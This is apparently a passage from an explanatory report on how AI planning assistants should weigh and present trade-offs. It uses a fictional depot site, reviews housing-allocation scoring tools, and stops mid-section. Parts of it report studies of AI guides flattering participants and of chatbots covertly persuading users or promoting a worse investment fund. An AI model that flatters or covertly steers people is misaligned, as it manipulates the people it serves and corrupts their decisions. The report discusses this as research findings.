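The reward also leaves out rents, sunlight, building costs and land ownership. The amount of housing is an input, and in both Beijing cases the existing residential blocks stayed where they were. The program could therefore recommend a site for a clinic, but a household looking for a flat could not affect the result. A and C would differ by 70 points for the depot's waiting households, and this reward has no term that would reflect that difference.

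The weight α works like the weights in the depot example. Zheng and colleagues produced a service-focused plan with α set to 2 and a green plan with α set to 0.5. They also changed the required numbers of facilities and parks, so the weight was not the only cause of the difference.

| | Service | Ecology |
|---|---|---|
| Service-focused plan | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Green plan | 0.43 | 0.89 |

At α = 1, the plans' rewards are 1.31 and 1.32, which is almost a tie. The tipping point between them is about 1.04.

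Zheng and colleagues present the program as an assistant for planners, and say that real planning must also consider land ownership, segregation and gentrification. Researchers continue to build on it. *Transit-Oriented Land Use Planning Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites it as evidence that the method can generate layouts. Yong, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Intelli-Planner*, added measures of the local economy, equity and the satisfaction of simulated stakeholders. Their equity measure compares how far the best-placed and worst-placed residential areas are from the nearest school and hospital. The system keeps existing residential areas and replans the rest, so this measure leaves out people who don't have a home in the area.

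### Simulated stakeholders that vote

Giving each party a vote seems to solve the problem of a single reward. In *AI Agent as Urban Planner*, Qian, Mao and colleagues (2023) built a system with five types of software agent, representing planners, developers, and residents with low, middle and high incomes. The agents vote on the land use of each plot available for change. The researchers tested the system on Kendall Square in Cambridge, Massachusetts, using data on 749 plots.

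They manually scored the agents' interests in a table, using 0 for no expected benefit, 0.5 for some and 1 for the most. The totals in the last row were not in the original table.

| | Homes | Offices | Green space | Shops and business | Facilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planners | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Developers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Low-income residents | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Middle-income residents | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
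| High-income residents | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total | 4 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 3 | 3 |

According to this table, low-income residents get nothing from new homes, and developers gain as much from green space as from homes. Green space has the highest total, and the finished plan turned the core of Kendall Square into a continuous green area. If the low-income residents' score for homes were 1 instead of 0, homes would have the highest total, at 5. The plan might not have changed, because the agents' rewards had other parts, but anyone using the system should ask how that 0 was chosen.

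The full reward is a weighted sum of four parts, though the paper does not give the weights: the agent's own benefit, its benefit from nearby plots, the density and variety of land uses across the district, and equity. The equity part penalises differences in how many of their votes succeed, both among the three income groups and between residents and professionals. A group could therefore count as fairly treated if it won its share of votes on small plots but lost the one vote that affected its rent.

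The voting system scored 1.019 on the combined measure of density and variety, compared with 1.018 for a version with a single planner. The voting system did better on the equity score, which measures what the researchers had trained it to improve. Their sustainability score was 167% higher than the existing district's, but it measures only the density of green and commercial land.

No actual residents voted, and no agent represented people who wanted to move in. Choosing how many votes to give such an agent would amount to setting *w*.

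### Showing the efficient options and stopping

An assistant could avoid choosing a rule by removing only the options that are worse than another option for some group and better for none. This would remove none of the three depot schemes, because all are Pareto-efficient. The filter is more useful when a generator has produced 500 layouts, many of them bad.

Even then, the assistant shouldn't apply the test too strictly. If one layout scores one point lower than another for renters and the same for everyone else, the gap is probably smaller than the error in the forecast, and a planner may have a good reason to keep the lower-scoring layout.

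### Compensation and bargaining

In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed that a change counts as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. Suppose every flat at the depot sells for £250,000. The developer would make £4.2 million from B and £13 million from C, a difference of £8.8 million. If each owner household would accept C instead of B for £10,000, and each renter household for £4,000, compensation would total £3.8 million, well below the developer's extra £8.8 million, so C passes the test.

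An assistant that reports that C "passes a compensation test" should also say whether anyone will be paid. The result depends on whether the losers are asked how much they would accept to allow C or how much they would pay to prevent it. If the owners wanted £30,000 each to accept C, compensation would total £9.8 million and C would fail. The same owners might be able to pay only £5,000 each to prevent it, so the test protects people more when it is based on their having a right to the present view.

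English planning law rarely allows cash payments to neighbours for a housing scheme, but governments use them in other cases. In March 2025 the UK government announced electricity discounts of up to £2,500 over ten years for households within 500 metres of new pylons. For the depot, better noise insulation or a new path might be easier to arrange, provided it helps the people who lose out.

Formal bargaining rules start from what each party would get without a deal. The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that the parties should choose the option with the highest product of gains over that starting point. Suppose the depot stays empty without a deal, which scores 50 for owners, 50 for renters and 10 for waiting households. C is ruled out because it leaves owners below 50. The product of gains is 40 × 10 × 5 = 2,000 for A and 5 × 15 × 35 = 2,625 for B, so B is the choice under Nash's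 rule.

If owners scored the empty depot at 60 instead, they would reject B as well, leaving only A. A developer that insists on 15% would refuse both A and B. If owners and the developer could each refuse, there would be no deal and the depot would stay empty. Bargaining therefore favours whoever can most easily do without an agreement. It also gives owners a veto they don't have in law, since a council can approve a scheme despite their objections.

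*EquiCity game* (Nourian, Azadi and colleagues, 2024) describes a less formal approach. Players role-play the parties to a development, such as turning an old factory into a dense neighbourhood, and propose how to divide the space. The software pools their proposals, shows the results and lets them try again. According to Geoversity's *The EquiCity Game* (2025), the researchers aimed to support negotiation because they believed no solution could fully satisfy everyone. The game does not yet measure equity. It also does not yet include budget limits, so players can agree on a plan that nobody could afford.

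### Negotiative alignment

In *Negotiative Alignment*, Mushkani, Berard and Koseki (2025) propose that AI systems keep disagreements visible and adjust the weight given to each group as people negotiate. They base this on a study with 35 Montreal residents, including wheelchair users, older people, immigrants and members of sexual and gender minorities.

The researchers interviewed 28 of the participants. Twelve people rated photographs of 20 streets from 1 to 4 on inclusivity, accessibility, beauty and practicality, then discussed their ratings in groups of three to five. Seventeen people ranked seven of the photographs on 12 criteria. Some participants from sexual and gender minorities gave one street 4 for accessibility, while wheelchair users gave it 1. Averaging these scores would have suggested a street of middling quality, although some people could hardly use it.

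Discussion resolved some disagreements, such as those that arose because someone had not noticed a ramp, but those based on values or experience mostly remained. This distinction is useful to a council because an officer can settle a dispute about a ramp by looking, but not one about whether the park matters more than the homes.

Only 12 people rated the streets, so a "group" may sometimes have been one or two people. The study had no comparison group from the majority population, so it cannot show whether these residents disagreed with one another more than other people do. The residents were also judging existing streets, and nobody in the exercise stood to gain or lose a home.

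In the proposed system, each group has a weight, and the software raises the weights of the groups that disagree most with the current result. Mushkani and colleagues tried it on six groups' ratings of one street's inclusivity (3.0, 2.0, 1.7, 2.0, 2.0 and 1.7). The plain average was 2.07. After two rounds, the weight of the group that had given 3.0 had risen from 17% to 32%, and the combined rating had risen to 2.20. The participants' discussion had produced a rating of 2.6, so the software moved the result about a quarter of the way from the plain average to the participants' rating.

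Giving weight to disagreement also gives people a reason to exaggerate. Ordinary averages already have this problem. Conitzer and colleagues describe someone who thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6. By reporting 0, this person lowers the average from 5 to 4, closer to their own view. If their weight also grew as they moved away from the others, they would gain even more by exaggerating.

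The median, or middle score, is hard to manipulate by exaggerating because an extreme score moves it no further than a moderately low one. Among the depot's 900 households, the median is 60 for A, 55 for B and 50 for C, so A would win. But A would still win if the waiting households' score for it fell from 15 to 0, so the median can fail to reflect how much some people stand to lose.

Mushkani and colleagues acknowledge that the starting weights strongly affect the result, and that standard bargaining rules assume the parties bargain on equal terms, which they do not. The most practical part of their proposal is a record of every weight and every change to it, which lets a losing group see where it lost. A council could keep such a record without letting software change the weights.

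Conitzer and colleagues argue more broadly for using social choice theory, the study of how groups combine preferences, to guide AI systems. They say developers should decide openly who gives input, in what form, and how the system combines it, but they recommend no single rule. They also suggest that people who disagree strongly could each have their own AI system. That works for the parties' own assistants, but the town has only one depot, so somebody still has to choose what to build there.

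### Does declining to rank only move the decision?

A sceptic may say that an assistant that declines to rank the options gives power to whoever acts next, such as an officer who decides which scheme to describe first or a committee elected only by current residents. If councillors care mainly about their voters, they will act as though *w* were close to 0 and choose the park. On this view, an assistant with a published rule that counts waiting households would be fairer than one that leaves the choice to people with a reason to ignore them.

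Much of this is right, since someone has to decide and leaving the decision to a committee is not neutral. But councillors, unlike a default setting, must act within the law and can hear an argument that nobody anticipated, and voters can remove them. If a supplier sets *w* to 0.75, the same preference for residents could affect every council that buys the software, even though none of them had voted for it.

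The objection is strongest when the assistant gives no further help. It can instead report which option wins under each rule and at what weights the winner changes. If the committee then chooses A based on average scores, anyone can see that it gave a waiting household less than 0.79 of a resident's weight. Councillors may have good reasons for that, such as a promise in the local plan to keep the site open, but they would have to state them.

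When officers make large numbers of decisions, leaving every case open could produce inconsistent results that nobody would notice. Councillors could instead adopt a rule in advance, test it on past cases and publish it. English law generally prevents public bodies from following a policy so rigidly that they refuse to consider exceptions, so officers must still be able to depart from the rule and explain why. For a site like the depot, where a small change in one weight changes the top-ranked option from a park to 260 homes, the assistant should leave the ranking to the committee.

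## Presenting trade-offs

A committee that ranks the depot schemes itself still depends on a report that someone else laid out. Even if every fact in the report is correct, the order of the columns, the colours on a map or the adjective in front of "homes" can favour one scheme. Experiments have measured several of these effects, but mostly on voters, survey panels and officials solving puzzles, so their size may differ for a planning committee.

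### Order and defaults

Daniel Ho and Kosuke Imai's *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment* (2008) measures the effect of being listed first on ballots in California, where a lottery sets the order of candidates. In general elections, being first helped only minor-party and nonpartisan candidates. In primaries, where party labels can't guide the choice, it helped candidates of every kind and might have changed the winner in about 9% of races. Order therefore seems to matter most when people have little other information to guide them, as might be true of a councillor late in a long agenda.

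The middle option also has an advantage. In *Choice Based on Reasons* (1989), Itamar Simonson found that a product attracts more buyers when it sits between two extremes. Option B looks like the compromise because A has fewer homes and C has more. If the council replaced A with a scheme for 400 homes, C would look like the compromise instead. The assistant should sort the options by a plain fact, such as the number of homes, and say who chose the smallest and largest schemes.

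Software can also give too much space to whatever comes first in its source. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, split news interviews and product reviews into thirds and compared each part with an AI summary of the whole. In 5.94% of cases, the summary was noticeably closer to the beginning than to the middle. The share is small, and the models were small or from the GPT-3.5 generation, but this bias could hide an objection that follows two polite paragraphs. One of the more effective remedies was to summarise each third separately, at equal length, and join the results.

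A default is the option that applies when nobody chooses. For *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people online whether they would donate their organs. When people had to opt in, 42% agreed to donate, compared with 82% when they had to opt out. *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2017) found that, in decision tasks, serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel were more likely than other people to stick with whichever policy was presented as the status quo.

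A report on the depot could call the empty site "the current position", which would help the case for refusal. If the local plan allocates the site for housing, the report could just as truthfully call that allocation the current position, which would help the case for approval. The assistant should state both facts without calling either one the current position.

### Gains, losses and the point of comparison

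In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600. One programme would save 200 for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. A second group read the same choice described in deaths. Under the first programme, 400 would die for certain. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would.

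When a World Bank team repeated the test on the bank's own staff, 75% chose the certain option when outcomes were described as lives saved and 34% when they were described as deaths, according to IGC's *Focusing behavioural economics on development professionals*. In *Biased Policy Professionals*, Banuri, Dercon and Gauri also found that framing affected World Bank and British aid officials, who tended to read evidence in line with their ideology. Professional experience is therefore weak protection against these biases. However, the framing tests offered a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble, so we can't tell from them how far wording would shift a choice between three building schemes.

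The same fact in a planning report can often be framed as a gain or a loss. If waiting households filled every new home, B would house 120 of the 400 and leave 280 without a home there. Owners lose 35 points if the committee moves from A to B, and gain 35 if it moves from C to B. The assistant should compare every option with the same starting point and, when a figure divides a group in two, give the numbers for both parts.

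### Totals and rounding

HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* found that officials still put too much emphasis on the benefit-cost ratio, which is a proposal's benefits divided by its costs. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026*, issued in February, therefore told them that no single measure is enough to judge value for money, and that they should not reject a proposal for falling below a fixed ratio. It also set out a summary table with columns for effects that nobody can price, effects on public finances, and effects on different groups and places. London Datastore's *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review* explains that decision-makers had asked for a clearer overall picture.

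A benefit-cost ratio also depends on whether the analyst counts harm as a cost or subtracts it from the benefits. Suppose a scheme has £12 million of benefits and £4 million of costs, and does £4 million of harm to neighbours. The ratio is 12 / 8 = 1.5 if the harm is counted as a cost, and 8 / 4 = 2 if it is subtracted from the benefits. The net benefit is £4 million either way.

Rounding can create a tie or a clear winner. Averaged over all 900 households, depot schemes A, B and C score 50.0, 52.8 and 55.6. Rounded to the nearest five, they score 50, 55 and 55, so B and C tie. Rounded to the nearest ten, they score 50, 50 and 60, so C seems far ahead. An assistant should round figures only as far as the forecast error justifies, and use the same rule for every option.

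### Maps and images of finished schemes

A map of lost sunlight needs a threshold for each colour. Suppose that under option B 20 gardens would lose more than an hour of sun on 21 December and another 45 would lose between ten minutes and an hour. The map would show 65 red gardens if red started at ten minutes, but only 20 if it started at an hour. Mark Monmonier's *How to Lie with Maps* (1991) collects many examples of this kind. The size of each shape matters too, because one large garden makes a bigger red area on the map than a block of 30 rented flats.

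A map can leave out a whole group because of the area it covers. A close-up of the depot shows every neighbour's roof, but households waiting for housing live elsewhere and do not appear at any scale, so a table beside the map has to include them.

Dubey, Hardy and colleagues (2024), in *AI-generated visuals of car-free US cities help improve support for sustainable policies*, tested how images affect support for a proposed transport bill. About 1,500 Americans read the bill and saw photographs of existing streets. One group then read a description of each street after the changes, another saw a simple cartoon of it, and the rest saw a photorealistic AI image. On a scale from 1 to 10, average support was 5.4 with text, 6.0 with cartoons and 6.4 with AI images. A second study with new images had similar results.

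Much of the gain therefore came from showing people any picture at all. The images also differed in colour and other details, and all illustrated benefits. Support might have fallen if some had shown drawbacks, such as a bus queue in the rain. Participants did not know that AI had made the pictures.

Applicants send councils attractive images of their schemes. The council could ask for the same eye-level views of all three options, on the same winter afternoon and summer morning, including one from a shaded garden. Even these images would show what neighbours lose but not the crowded flat that a household waiting for a home would leave.

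### Loaded words

In *Opposition to development or opposition to developers?*, Monkkonen and Manville (2019) asked more than 1,300 adults in Los Angeles County about an imaginary apartment building on their block. Everyone read a favourable description that mentioned "tasteful" architecture and a city that "badly needs more housing". Four groups also read a short argument against the building, and a control group did not.

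| Argument added | Share opposed |
|---|---|
| None | 28% |
| More traffic and less parking | 38% |
| Strain on parks and schools | 38% |
| Harm to the neighbourhood's character | 43% |
| Special permit and large profit for the developer | 48% |

Each argument ran to three or four sentences, so the word "character" alone did not cause the 15-point rise. As evidence on single words, Monkkonen and Manville cite a study in which white suburban residents were more likely to support subsidised homes called "lifecycle housing" than the same homes called "affordable housing".

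"Character" can mean height, building materials, quiet or the kind of people who live on a street. A report can replace the word with the fact at issue, such as "a four-storey building beside two-storey houses". "Need" can mean the official figure in the local plan, the number of households on a register or strong demand, so the assistant should state the number and its source.

Softening a text can also distort it. Alessa and colleagues found that AI summaries changed the overall tone of their source in 21.86% of cases, and in news interviews a shift from negative to neutral was among the most common changes. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that when people wrote essays on whether money buys happiness, the share that took no side was 68.9% higher among those who relied heavily on AI than among those who had no AI. If a resident writes that a scheme would force them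 out of their home, the softer summary "raised concerns about affordability" is inaccurate.

### A trade-off table for the depot

The table below has a row for each group and a column for each option. All its figures are fictional, and it compares every scheme with leaving the depot empty.

| Group and effect | A: 40 homes and a park | B: 120 homes | C: 260 homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 waiting households: new homes that a household on the local median income could rent | 12 (10–14) | 40 (35–45) | 85 (75–95) |
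| 300 owner households: gardens losing over an hour of sun on 21 December | 0 | 20 (17–23) | 60 (54–66) |
| 200 renter households: monthly rent in the 50 cheapest homes after five years | £10 lower to £10 higher | £30 lower to £20 higher | £50 lower to £40 higher |
| Later residents: hours a year above 26°C in the hottest flats in 2080 | 60–150 | 80–200 | 150–400 |
| Developer: profit margin | 4% (1–7%); may not build | 14% (11–17%) | 20% (15–24%) |

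The three resident and waiting groups are listed in order of size. Rents have no central figure because studies have found effects in both directions for the cheapest homes. The Los Angeles results suggest that showing the developer's margin may turn readers against C, so the report should explain that the margin is included because it affects whether a scheme gets built.

The table has no total and no colours. If the assistant coloured the best figure in each row green, readers would probably count the green cells, and adding a second row about owners could give A another green cell.

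A councillor who wants a total can open a second panel, based on the 0–100 scores, and enter a weight for a waiting household. The box starts empty, because any number already in it would act as a default. At 0.8, the averages are 53.4 for A, 53.5 for B and 52.7 for C, and the panel should warn that a lead of 0.1 is too small to mean anything. Below it, one sentence gives the tipping points:

> By average score, A ranks first if a waiting household counts for less than about 0.79 of a resident household, B ranks first between about 0.79 and 0.84, and C ranks first above that.

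The Treasury calls such points switching values and expects analysts to report them for at least the preferred option. Its template also labels the rows "preferred option", "more ambitious option" and "less ambitious option". Those names may suit a department arguing for its own project, but describing C to a planning committee as "more ambitious" would praise it.

### A slanted paragraph and a fair one

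Here is a slanted paragraph about option B. Its figures are consistent with the fictional forecasts, and the phrases that favour B are in italics.

> Option B *strikes a sensible balance*. It delivers 120 *much-needed* homes while *respecting the character of the area*. *Only* 20 gardens would see *some* loss of winter sun, and nearby rents *could fall by £30 a month*. B scores 53 out of 100, *ahead of the park option*.

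A fairer version would be:

> Option B would provide 120 homes, compared with 40 under A and 260 under C. Households on the local median income could afford to rent about 40 of the 120. About 20 gardens would lose over an hour of sun on 21 December, compared with none under A and about 60 under C. Rents in the cheapest nearby homes could be £30 a month lower or £20 higher than if the depot stayed empty. The buildings would be four storeys high, next to two-storey houses.

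| Slanted wording | What the fair version does |
|---|---|
| "strikes a sensible balance" | Leaves out the verdict |
| "much-needed" | Compares the number of homes with A and C |
| "respecting the character of the area" | Gives the heights |
| "only" and "some" | Says how much sun, and compares A and C |
| "could fall by £30 a month" | Gives both ends of the range |
| "ahead of the park option" | Drops the total, which also hid C's higher score of 56 |

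An opponent could slant the same forecasts the other way by writing that B "abandons 280 families" and "plunges 20 gardens into shade". Before publishing a paragraph, an officer could ask a supporter and an opponent of the scheme to underline anything they think is unfair.

### An immersive briefing and two AI guides

In *Beyond the Townhall*, Hausladen, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026) tested how the format of a briefing affects what people remember, ask and decide. They adapted a real plan to remove parking from a street in Lausanne, Switzerland, and add cycle lanes, trees and benches. Two hundred online participants, mostly in the UK, played citizens of an invented city. About half read text with still images. The rest watched narrated 360-degree videos that presented the same facts and tied each one to a place along the street.

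Everyone could then talk to two AI guides. Flo gave factual answers from material the researchers had prepared. Gustavo asked open questions and encouraged people to consider trade-offs and other points of view. Finally, the participants voted.

When asked what they remembered, people who saw the videos wrote more than people who read the text, an average of 22.3 words compared with 15.9, and got more of the numbers right. In the part about trees, text readers more often recalled the lost parking, while video viewers focused more on the environmental benefits. A council could therefore give everyone the same facts in different formats and still leave one group thinking more about losses.

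Participants' questions also differed, though less clearly. Among those who saw the videos, 54% of questions to Flo were about topics in the briefing, compared with 45% among those who read the text, but this difference could be due to chance. When talking to Gustavo, 63% of the video group named someone who would benefit from the new street, compared with 44% of the text group. The briefing followed the city's documents, which gave neither the cost nor the building time. Flo had both, but only 36% of participants asked about cost and 15% about timing, so most people voted without hearing either from Flo. Briefings should include facts that could decide a vote.

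In the vote, 97% of the video group and 95% of the text group approved the scheme. Approval was so high that the experiment could not have detected much of an increase. Hausladen and colleagues cite an earlier study of a park design, in which an immersive display also improved recall but did not change the result of a ballot of 1,302 residents.

Online comments on the real Lausanne project were mostly hostile. Hausladen and colleagues suggest that the design of comment sections partly explains the contrast with the participants' approval. But the participants also had no parking space to lose and had read a briefing that stressed the benefits, so their approval is weak evidence of what residents of the street would accept.

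Eight participants, or 4%, complained without prompting that the guides, especially Gustavo, flattered them or agreed too readily. Others called the AI a "salesperson" for the project. A guide that praises whatever a resident believes cannot help them weigh a trade-off. The researchers recommend setting such guides to challenge people's views and ask fewer follow-up questions. Four participants were hostile to the scheme throughout, and Gustavo failed to get them to consider another view.

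### How much can an assistant persuade?

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports the largest test of covert persuasion in everyday chatbot use. The researchers gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, one group's chatbot began to argue against the user's opinion on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally, and it continued to do so for eight weeks. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the same period, then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

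Covert argument moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, a change too small to distinguish from zero, although a finer scale showed a slight effect. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved support by 21 points. The covert chatbot seldom had a chance to raise basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject. Its remarks were also short, and users whose conversations gave it more chances were no more persuaded. Users still rated the covert chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

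This is less reassuring for planning than it sounds. An officer opens a planning assistant to read about the depot, so a slanted tool would have a chance to influence the officer every time. Velez and colleagues came closer to that situation in a side experiment, where they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot secretly instructed to present it favourably. Relative to the normal spread of opinion, the effect was about five times that of eight weeks of covert argument, and more than half of it remained three weeks later.

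Persuasion can also affect which option people choose from a list. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) had people choose a free e-book with the help of a search engine or a chatbot, and secretly marked a fifth of the books for promotion. Persuasion by chatbots nearly tripled the rate at which people chose a promoted book. Choosing a book matters less than planning 260 homes, but the task resembles asking an assistant to help pick a layout from a long list.

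The choice of supplier also matters. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared seven leading models in experiments with 19,145 people. The models outperformed standard campaign advertisements, but some were much more persuasive than others.

### Can a report be neutral?

The philosopher John Rawls distinguished three kinds of neutrality. A procedure is neutral if people can justify it without relying on one side's values. An aim is neutral if nobody intends to favour a side. An effect is neutral if no side gains. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) explains that Rawls thought neutrality of effect impossible because institutions inevitably influence which views flourish.

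Defenders of balance by procedure accept this. They ask only that a council fix its rules before it sees the results: the same indicators, space and image angles for every option, and a chance for each party to correct the draft. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, take a related view. They argue that complete neutrality is out of reach but that a system can come closer to it or move further away. They describe eight ways to approximate it, four of which concern a single answer. If a councillor asked whether to approve option C, an assistant could respond in these ways:

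| Approach | What the assistant would do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Decline to answer | The councillor gets no help |
| Avoidance | State that C has 260 homes | The chosen fact may imply an answer |
| Several reasonable views | Give the best cases for and against | Someone must decide which views are reasonable |
| Stated bias | Recommend C and label the values behind the advice | The advice still influences people |

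Critics reply that presenting "both sides" favours whoever is already ahead. Fisher and colleagues note that taking no position tends to help the stronger party. Hausladen and colleagues make a similar point about streets, where debate often starts from the assumption that cars come first. A two-sided report on the depot would probably feature the developer and the neighbours but leave out the waiting households. If councillors then felt unable to decide and put off the vote, the site would stay empty.

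But an evenly balanced report helps whichever side the rules favour in a close case, which is not always the side defending the status quo. For a site inside a town, such as the depot, England's new national policy favours approval when harms and benefits look equal. The assistant can address much of this objection by giving every affected group a row instead of looking for two sides, and by stating how law and policy apply to close cases.

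Others conclude that an assistant should state its values and recommend an option. English planning officers already recommend decisions, and readers can discount advice if they know its source's priorities. They can't do this if an assistant hides its leanings behind a balanced tone.

People may not discount an assistant's advice even when its interest is disclosed. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) offered people two investment funds, one of which was plainly better. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund cut the share of people choosing the better one by almost 30 percentage points. Its influence was just as strong when the researchers presented it as a bank's chatbot with a disclosed interest in the choice. Human advisers with an incentive to promote a fund also swayed people, but less. If disclosure has so little effect when one option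 is plainly worse, it may have even less in the depot case, where no option is plainly worse.

A conditional recommendation keeps most of the benefit. The assistant could recommend C if waiting households count as much as residents, A if they count three-quarters as much, and B if the worst-off group matters most. Councillors would get usable advice, but they would have to choose the condition themselves. A reader who sees only one of these recommendations can still be misled, so the assistant should never print one without the others.

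### Value choices to print beside every output

Because readers copy tables and paragraphs out of long reports, the value choices should appear beside each one. For the depot, the note could read:

- **Who counts:** owners, renters, waiting households, later residents and the developer.
- **Weights:** none set; any total must state the weight of a waiting household.
- **Comparison:** the depot left empty, with rents forecast for five years ahead.
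- **Evidence:** no central rent figure, because studies of the cheapest homes disagree.
- **Order:** options by number of homes; resident and waiting groups by size.
- **Left out:** construction noise, traffic and neighbours' attachment to the street.
- **Approved by:** the officer or committee that made these choices, with the date.

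## Allocating scarce homes and housing targets by formula

If the committee approves option B and the developer builds it, 400 waiting households may want 120 homes, and someone has to choose who moves in. An officer can rewrite a draft report and councillors can reject a recommendation, but when an agency allocates homes in order of score, the score determines who gets one. The number of homes a district plans for often comes from a formula too.

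### How the VI-SPDAT scored people

In the 1980s and 1990s, American homeless services mostly helped people in the order they arrived or by something close to a lottery, according to Vox's *Homeless people in the US aren't getting the services they need* (2024). Since 2012 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has required the areas it funds to assess everyone in a standard way and put the most vulnerable first, but it left those areas to define much of what "most vulnerable" means. In a 2015 brief quoted by Texas Homeless Network (2023), HUD told communities to decide for themselves which factors matter most.

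Many areas chose a ready-made questionnaire, the Vulnerability Index – Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT), from the consultancy OrgCode and the charity Community Solutions. More than a quarter of the roughly 400 local homelessness systems in the US reported using it in 2015, according to the USC Center for AI in Society's *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement* (2023).

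The version for single adults asked about a person's housing history, risks such as violence and emergency hospital visits, daily life, and health. Answers that suggested a risk added points, up to a total of 17. A score of 0 to 3 led to no housing programme, 4 to 7 pointed to rapid re-housing (temporary help with rent), and 8 or more pointed to permanent supportive housing (a long-term subsidised home with support staff).

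Adding up points assumes that different risks matter equally. A debt to a former landlord could add one point, and so could a serious heart or kidney condition. *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (2023) criticises the tool because its weights and cut-offs were not based on data about what happened to people afterwards. The cut-offs also did not depend on how many people were arriving, so Los Angeles could give priority to more people than it had homes for.

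A high score did not guarantee a home, even when one was available. In Los Angeles, a case manager used the score to enrol someone for a type of housing, but some landlords could still turn the person down (Jo, Tang and colleagues, 2022, *Fairness in Contextual Resource Allocation Systems*). Caseworkers described many cases in which no landlord would accept a Black client.

### Unreliable scores and racial gaps

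Molly Brown and colleagues tested the questionnaire on records from a county in the American Midwest in *Reliability and Validity of the Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT) in Real-World Implementation* (2018). They found that a person's score was not stable enough from one interview to the next and did not significantly predict whether that person would return to homeless services. Small errors matter a great deal near the cut-off, because scoring 8 instead of 7 qualifies a person for a permanent home.

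*Coordinated Entry Systems* (2019), a C4 Innovations study of assessments from Oregon, Virginia and Washington State, found that people of colour scored lower on average than white people. The Los Angeles Times (2023) reported a similar gap for Black and Latino people in Los Angeles, where Black people were about 9% of the county's population but 30% of those without homes. Such comparisons are possible in Los Angeles because the Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority (LAHSA) released data on everyone it had assessed from August 2016 to August 2021. The agency acknowledged "troubling racial disparities".

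A lower average score does not by itself prove bias, since one group might really face less risk. The way the tool collected information is a stronger reason for suspicion. It relied on people telling a stranger about drug use, mental illness or violence. Someone who distrusts officials will disclose less, and someone who has never been able to see a doctor may have an illness but no diagnosis to report, so their scores would understate their risk.

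The USC Center for AI in Society surveyed 45 service providers in Los Angeles in 2020. Of these, 13% thought the tool worked "very well" for white clients, compared with 6% for Black clients and 4% for Latino clients. Those percentages represent about six, three and two people, so the survey is weak evidence of a racial difference, but it is good evidence that staff had little confidence in the tool for any group.

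In December 2020 OrgCode announced that it would phase out the VI-SPDAT, citing concerns about racial equity. It said it had designed the questionnaire as a first screen, but many areas had let the score decide who got housing.

### What Los Angeles and others use now

Los Angeles spent three years developing a replacement questionnaire. Researchers worked with a board of 20 people, most of whom had been homeless. Together they first agreed to measure vulnerability by "adverse events" in county records, such as jail, hospital stays, psychiatric holds and death. The researchers then used a statistical model to find the questions that best predicted those events, which cut the questionnaire from 35 questions to 19. Board members thought an early version was too short and left out important subjects, so the researchers revised it. The board also reworded most of the questions to make them clearer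 and less distressing.

In a pilot with 18 case managers and 49 clients, both groups were comfortable with the new wording. The pilot did not test whether the new tool changes who gets a home or how they fare afterwards. *Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool (LA HAT) Training* reports that the finished tool has replaced the VI-SPDAT for adults and that the city's agencies were training staff on it by April 2026.

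Basing the questions on outcomes addresses one of the main criticisms of the old tool, but the outcome records are flawed too. Jail records depend on where the police patrol as well as on how people behave, and hospital records leave out people who avoid hospitals. A model trained on these records will rate people as low risk when their suffering goes unrecorded.

Other areas have taken different approaches. Fort Worth, Texas, replaced the VI-SPDAT with its own Housing Assessment Tool in 2022, according to Texas Homeless Network. Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, switched in 2020 to a model that uses government records, largely without an interview, to predict jail, psychiatric admission and frequent emergency visits. The Seattle area would also like to return to administrative data because it is less invasive than a questionnaire. In the meantime, a presentation by its homelessness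 authority, KCRHA (2025), described a pilot in which shelter staff use a short vulnerability assessment to match residents to supportive housing.

None of these tools increases the number of homes. LAHSA reports 27,994 placements in permanent housing in the Los Angeles area in 2024, and says that on 11 June 2026 HUD announced the immediate suspension of all its funding to the agency and the local system. Such a cut could easily matter more to a person on the list than any change in the questions.

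### The most vulnerable or those whom housing helps most

Every tool described so far ranks people by how badly they are likely to do without housing. An agency could instead rank them by how much difference a home would make. Suppose moving from the street to a supported flat would cut one man's chance of a crisis from 90% to 80%, and one woman's from 60% to 20%. He is more vulnerable, but the flat would reduce her risk by four times as much.

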